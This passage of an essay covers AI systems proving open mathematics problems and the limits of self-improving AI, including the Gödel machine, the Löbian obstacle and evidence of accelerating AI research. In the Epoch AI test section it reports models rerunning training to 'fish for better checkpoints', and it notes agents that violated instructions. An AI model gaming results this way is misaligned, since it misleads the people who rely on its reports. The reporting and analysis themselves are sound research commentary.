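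Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried the agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini translated into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the translated definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be new and correctly translated. The agent also proved a 1996 conjecture about graphs that a computer program called Graffiti had generated.

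### How the proof of problem 125 works

Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9. Set B contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 16. The question, open since 1996, was whether sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't.

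Counting pairs can't settle this, because there are more than enough pairs to cover every number. Below a million, A has 8,192 members and B has 1,024, which makes about 8.4 million pairs.

The proof instead uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so the largest sum of two such members is 206. Any other sum uses a member of A or B that is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum.

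In general, if both powers are close to some number N, the largest member of A below N is about N/2 and the largest member of B below N is about N/3. These add up to about 5N/6, so no sum of a member of A and a member of B lies between about 5N/6 and N.

The same gap then appears inside every larger block. Suppose that sums make up a share d of the numbers below M. Now choose a much closer match between a power of 3 and a power of 4, again near some N, and divide the numbers below M × N into M blocks of length N. Apart from a small overlap at the edges, a block can contain sums only if its position in the list, counting from 0, is itself a sum, and then only in its first five-sixths. The share of sums below M × N is therefore at most about

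(5/6) × d

Thirteen rounds bring the share below 10%, and further rounds bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The rounds can continue forever because powers of 3 and powers of 4 come close enough to each other relative to their size.

In one logged run, the full agent first guessed the answer and wrote four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but not the fourth, which contained most of the problem. The language model then split off two smaller claims, that suitable powers exist and that each match produces a gap. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything. The lemmas made the search feasible, and the language model found them without help.

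The first Lean version of the question used an easier definition of density, and people noticed and corrected this only after the agent had solved it. The agent then solved the corrected version as well.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the set contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 as results that resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one.

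People supplied the problems but little guidance. As Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the whole effort used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of this thinking, or 32 hours per result.

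OpenAI published Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the strictest tests on many of them, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, but mathematicians care about it mainly because it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

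In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product of the request. The paper lists Claude (2026) as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, while staff member Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier.

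On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of similar functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about how they worked. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work toward a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead, and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end.

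The proof descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the problem in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. The aim there is to show that an equation has few solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so many times over, as x³ does at 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each of n solutions counts M times, then

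n ≤ D/M

With D = 1,000 and M = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions.

Repeated zeros show up when someone differentiates a polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeats with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. They applied the lifts in a chain, and Claude suggested using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, which is a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

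The work also drew on a recent result from another company's model. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a Stepanov determinant, and ends on November 16 with the proof of the generalised hypothesis.

### What Lean confirmed

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper. Torres reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

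Four checks support the result. The theorem's statement was already in mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matched mathlib's statement, since a changed definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have turned it into an easier theorem. Finally, several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. That guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

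In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company fully formalized its results in Lean. But Torres describes a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader who wants to learn how the result works therefore can't assume that the written proof is right just because the Lean proof is.

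### New ideas or known methods

Mathematicians have given evidence for two readings of these proofs. The first is that AI has become very good at combining methods people had already developed. The Erdős proofs use standard tools such as the Chinese remainder theorem, which is used to find numbers with specified remainders. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof uses much of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

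Earlier work by people also helped make the Navier–Stokes result possible. On the day OpenAI announced the result, Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Alpöge had made on the problem by following a research programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

On the other reading, the proofs contain ideas that are themselves new. Alpöge calls the ideas from the simplified setting new and credits Claude with tens of surprising contributions after that. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to new ideas in the proof, and other number theorists are starting to discuss what those ideas might make possible. Alpöge is best placed to judge, but is also a co-discoverer and an Anthropic employee. Aaronson thinks that distilling the ideas from the code will take years, so a firm judgment about their originality is premature.

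The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds, because people's new concepts are combinations of earlier ones too. They usually differ from other combinations because they shorten many other proofs, and mathematicians will find out whether Claude's ideas do that only by trying to use them on other problems.

Another result from 2026 provides some direct evidence of how much a human idea can help AI solve such problems. An internal Anthropic model found faster methods for two basic computing problems, one of which is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Many computer scientists had assumed that no such methods existed. A researcher who helped write up the proof recognised the approach from an unsuccessful attempt with a student years earlier. The researcher then gave the student's 2023 notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models.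 Each disproved a related conjecture in under half an hour, and after a second prompt they completed most of the remaining work towards the full result. Without the notes, neither model managed this first step in three tries.

The test was small, with only one run per model when the notes were included, but it suggests that those two models needed the human idea to succeed. The stronger internal model found the same approach, presumably without having seen the notes, which had been unused since 2023. A better search could therefore replace the human idea. As the researcher points out, the internal model still relied on decades of published work.

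### Failed attempts and human choices

Most attempts at open problems failed.

| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Integer sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, some partly | About 9% |

These shares don't show which system is stronger, because the problems differ and some had received little attention from mathematicians. The cost of a successful attempt also understates the cost of finding a solution, because it leaves out the failed attempts. At $300 per problem, trying all 353 Erdős problems would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The actual cost was probably higher, since the agent kept working on unsolved problems for up to 3,000 sessions.

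Selection can also make AI look more capable than it is, if the problems it solves happen to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against this explanation. According to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, people had named it in advance as the sign of dangerously capable AI more often than any other problem. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035.

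AI systems solved these problems by searching better. Lean's axioms already implied each theorem, so nobody had to add new axioms, as Turing's ordinal logics do, and deductive closure was not the limit. The failures don't show that closure was the limit on other problems either, because an agent can give up after 3,000 sessions whether or not the axioms settle the question.

The successes don't show that AI can do without human concepts and problems. The models had learned from human mathematics, their proofs used definitions from mathlib, and in the Riemann case an expert chose the direction for much of the work. Minimo, the closest attempt so far to do without such human input, found only short proofs.

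## Whether the same limits bind a system that improves itself

The language model in AlphaProof Nexus was no better at mathematics after solving nine Erdős problems. A system that improves itself has to find changes to its own code or training, preferably ones that make the next change easier to find. If it accepts only changes that it has proved beneficial, its deductive closure limits which changes it can make. Systems that test changes instead can get past that limit, but the tests use time and computing power and can lead to wrong conclusions.

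### The Gödel machine

The purest example of deductive self-improvement is the theoretical program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula for scoring how well the machine does. As Schmidhuber explains in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), part of the initial code then generates pairs, each made up of a proposed program and a proposed proof. It stops when it has a valid proof that, in effect,

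expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the present code

Keeping the present code includes continuing to search. Suppose that the machine earns 10 points an hour and has 1,000 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 20 points an hour but would delete the proof searcher, which would rule out any further improvement. Switching now is worth 20,000 points. If another 100 hours of search would produce a program that earns 30 points an hour, waiting is worth

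100 × 10 + 900 × 30 = 28,000 points

The machine therefore can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite it does make globally optimal, because the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The proof also has to account for the computation needed to run the new code, so a sound proof would exclude the kind of rule that caused the utility problem in PRODIGY.

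The Gödel machine's guarantee that its rewrites are beneficial holds only if its axioms are true. A wrong axiom about the hardware could let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. The machine also misses any useful rewrite whose benefit doesn't follow from its axioms, and incompleteness means such rewrites can exist. Schmidhuber accepts this limit, promising only that the machine will remove slowdowns if their removal is "provable at all".

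Search cost is also a limit. The initial searcher can use a version of Levin's method, which may take impractically long to find the first rewrite. A later rewrite could replace this searcher with a faster one, but the machine first has to find that rewrite and prove that it is an improvement.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new program will make its own decisions by proof. Researchers say an agent tiles if it builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, the problem is how the original agent can trust the later ones to keep its goals.

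Suppose that an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

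The second step is the obstacle. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 covers any statement φ and any system T that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

To establish the second step for every possible action, T would therefore have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Adding the axiom "not φ" to T gives a larger system that can prove that T doesn't prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because if "not φ" led to a contradiction, T could prove φ. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The larger system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

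The agent can still check any particular proof and accept its conclusion. But a successor is useful largely because it will handle situations the agent hasn't worked through, so the agent needs a reason to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle and examined several partial ways around it. The simplest is to give the successor a weaker system. In Turing's sequence, T(5) includes a reflection principle for T(4), so an agent that uses T(5) can trust a successor that uses T(4). But each generation loses a level, so the sequence ends with the fifth successor, which uses T(0). Another construction lets every generation use the same system by putting an unspecified whole number κ into its proofs. An agent that learns of a successor's proof accepts the conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ. Neither method gives the agent the unrestricted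 trust that the second step requires.

Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason with probabilities and accept some risk. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong. For example, an agent that considers its successor's proofs 99.9% reliable can build the successor if the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties over generations, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

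### Testing changes instead of proving them

A program can also run a modified version of itself and measure how well it does. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues include among agents that rewrite their own code, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of self-rewriting but replaces the proofs with tests on programming tasks. AlphaZero's training similarly changed its network hundreds of thousands of times without proving that any change was an improvement.

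A self-improving system that relies on induction can adopt changes that a Gödel machine with the same axioms never could, because it doesn't need axioms from which the benefit follows or a proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. But like Dietterich's AQ11, it is making guesses, and some will be wrong.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are real improvements. Its test detects all 20 but also passes 5% of the other 980 by chance. The system adopts 69 changes, 49 of which are not improvements. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave only two or three of those 49, but the system would have to run 69 more tests. Repeating the tests does not help if they leave out something important.

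How far a system can improve this way depends on its verifier. Chen and colleagues rank verification signals by strength, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that the improvements researchers have demonstrated follow the same order. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard.

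### Training runs as expensive deductions

Even testing a new training method can be a kind of deduction, because the code, the data and the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices) determine the result of a training run. On parallel chips, engineers also have to fix the order of the arithmetic, because rounding can otherwise make two runs differ. Anyone with these inputs could in principle work out every weight of the finished model by hand. The inputs therefore determine whether the new method will lower the model's error, just as the rules of chess determine the value of the starting position. Researchers still do the run because they usually have no way to find out with less computation.

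Researchers can sometimes estimate the result of a large training run from smaller ones. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that they can use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The estimates are less useful for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a change to a model's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tried the change only at the small scale might well discard it, but the large run takes as much computation as 100,000 small ones. Davidson expects this problem to slow self-improvement only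 slightly, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

No calculation from a company's existing code can supply new data or facts about the world, such as how often a new chip fails or what users will ask for next year.

Data has been an important source of progress, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient.

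This gives the outside view less support than the figure of 12 suggests. Some of the gain came from collecting far more of the web, which is outside input, but some came from filtering out poor text, which is computation. An automated researcher could run those filtering experiments itself. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, and they didn't test data that models write themselves.

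### When improvements compound

For self-improvement to accelerate, each round must cut the cost of the next improvement by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose that every improvement multiplies the speed of research by a, and that the next improvement takes h times as much work. Each round then takes

h / a

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if a is greater than h and slows down if it is smaller. Mahoney's bound can't tell us which will happen, because it leaves out running time.

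The table shows two systems whose first improvement takes 100 days.

| Round | Compounding: a = 1.5, h = 1.2 | Stalling: a = 1.2, h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 80 days | 125 days |
| 3 | 64 days | 156 days |
| 4 | 51 days | 195 days |
| 5 | 41 days | 244 days |
| 10 | 13 days | 745 days |

The first system completes ten rounds in about 15 months, and the second takes about nine years. After ten rounds, the second does research about six times as fast as at the start and is still improving, but the difficulty of the problems has grown faster than its speed.

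The first series can't continue indefinitely, since it would fit infinitely many rounds into 500 days. Eventually, some part of the work could not be made any faster. For example, if training runs that the system couldn't shorten took 40 of the first 100 days, no later round could take less than 40 days, however quickly the system thought.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A shortage of computing power for experiments would appear at the second stage. A bottleneck at any stage could keep the loop from accelerating, so evidence about one stage can't establish whether it will accelerate.

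### Tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes close to measuring a single round of the self-improvement loop. Models had to invent a method for training a model further after pretraining, and the method had to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the models' results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

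On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye estimate 15%, and this gain apparently came from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method has a 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 reruns will beat it. People therefore had to check everything the models reported. A self-improving system that accepted such results would adopt changes that only looked better by chance.

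The models had code, data and a way to measure results, which together already implied what SDPO would achieve. Their failure therefore points to search cost rather than missing facts about the world. Knowing the answer removed only part of that cost, since newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several unsuccessful experiments.

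The test covers only one invention, chosen because it had worked. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably also fail to match it. The result shows that these models couldn't reliably produce this kind of advance on request, but it can't show how often a company running thousands of such attempts would succeed.

Kirgis and colleagues studied research that has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents two questions from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, which the submissions' own authors reviewed and rejected. The researchers also read the complete records of the agents' work and found that the agents had violated instructions and repeated certain kinds of mistake.

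An accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers miss much of what researchers do. The two cases support that argument, because the agents could write working code but couldn't turn it into research that experts accepted. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents date from July or earlier. The reviewers knew the questions better than anyone else, though they may have preferred their own approaches.

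### Signs that AI research is speeding up

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weak data, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a small experiment of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is direct evidence that a better model can reduce the time needed to make an improvement. Because the task stayed the same, the experiment does not measure how quickly improvements get harder to find.

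*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR also investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought automation was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Outsiders can't check this, because the public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

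Cotra, who works at METR but not on that report, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. In a simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power)

With no extra computing power, it takes four to nine times as much labour to discover better methods two to three times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure is now closer to ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If so, AI would have to speed up researchers more and more just to keep the new pace.

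The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning a year later, rather than a gain from automation. Davidson finds the evidence for automation more convincing and thinks it rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, but that bottlenecks could still appear later.

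Pretraining loss at OpenAI provides a separate measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of models since GPT-3.5 on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

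The exact size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and reports that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used little test data. Loss also doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

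The figures don't show what caused the fall either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. That would produce a sharp fall even if AI did none of the research.

Even if AI did most of the work, a single bend in the line wouldn't show that improvements compound. A one-time gain in research speed could make loss fall at a faster but steady rate, whereas compounding would keep shortening the time between equal improvements. We have less than a year of data since the bend, so telling these apart will take more generations of models and records of the computing power, data and human work that went into each.
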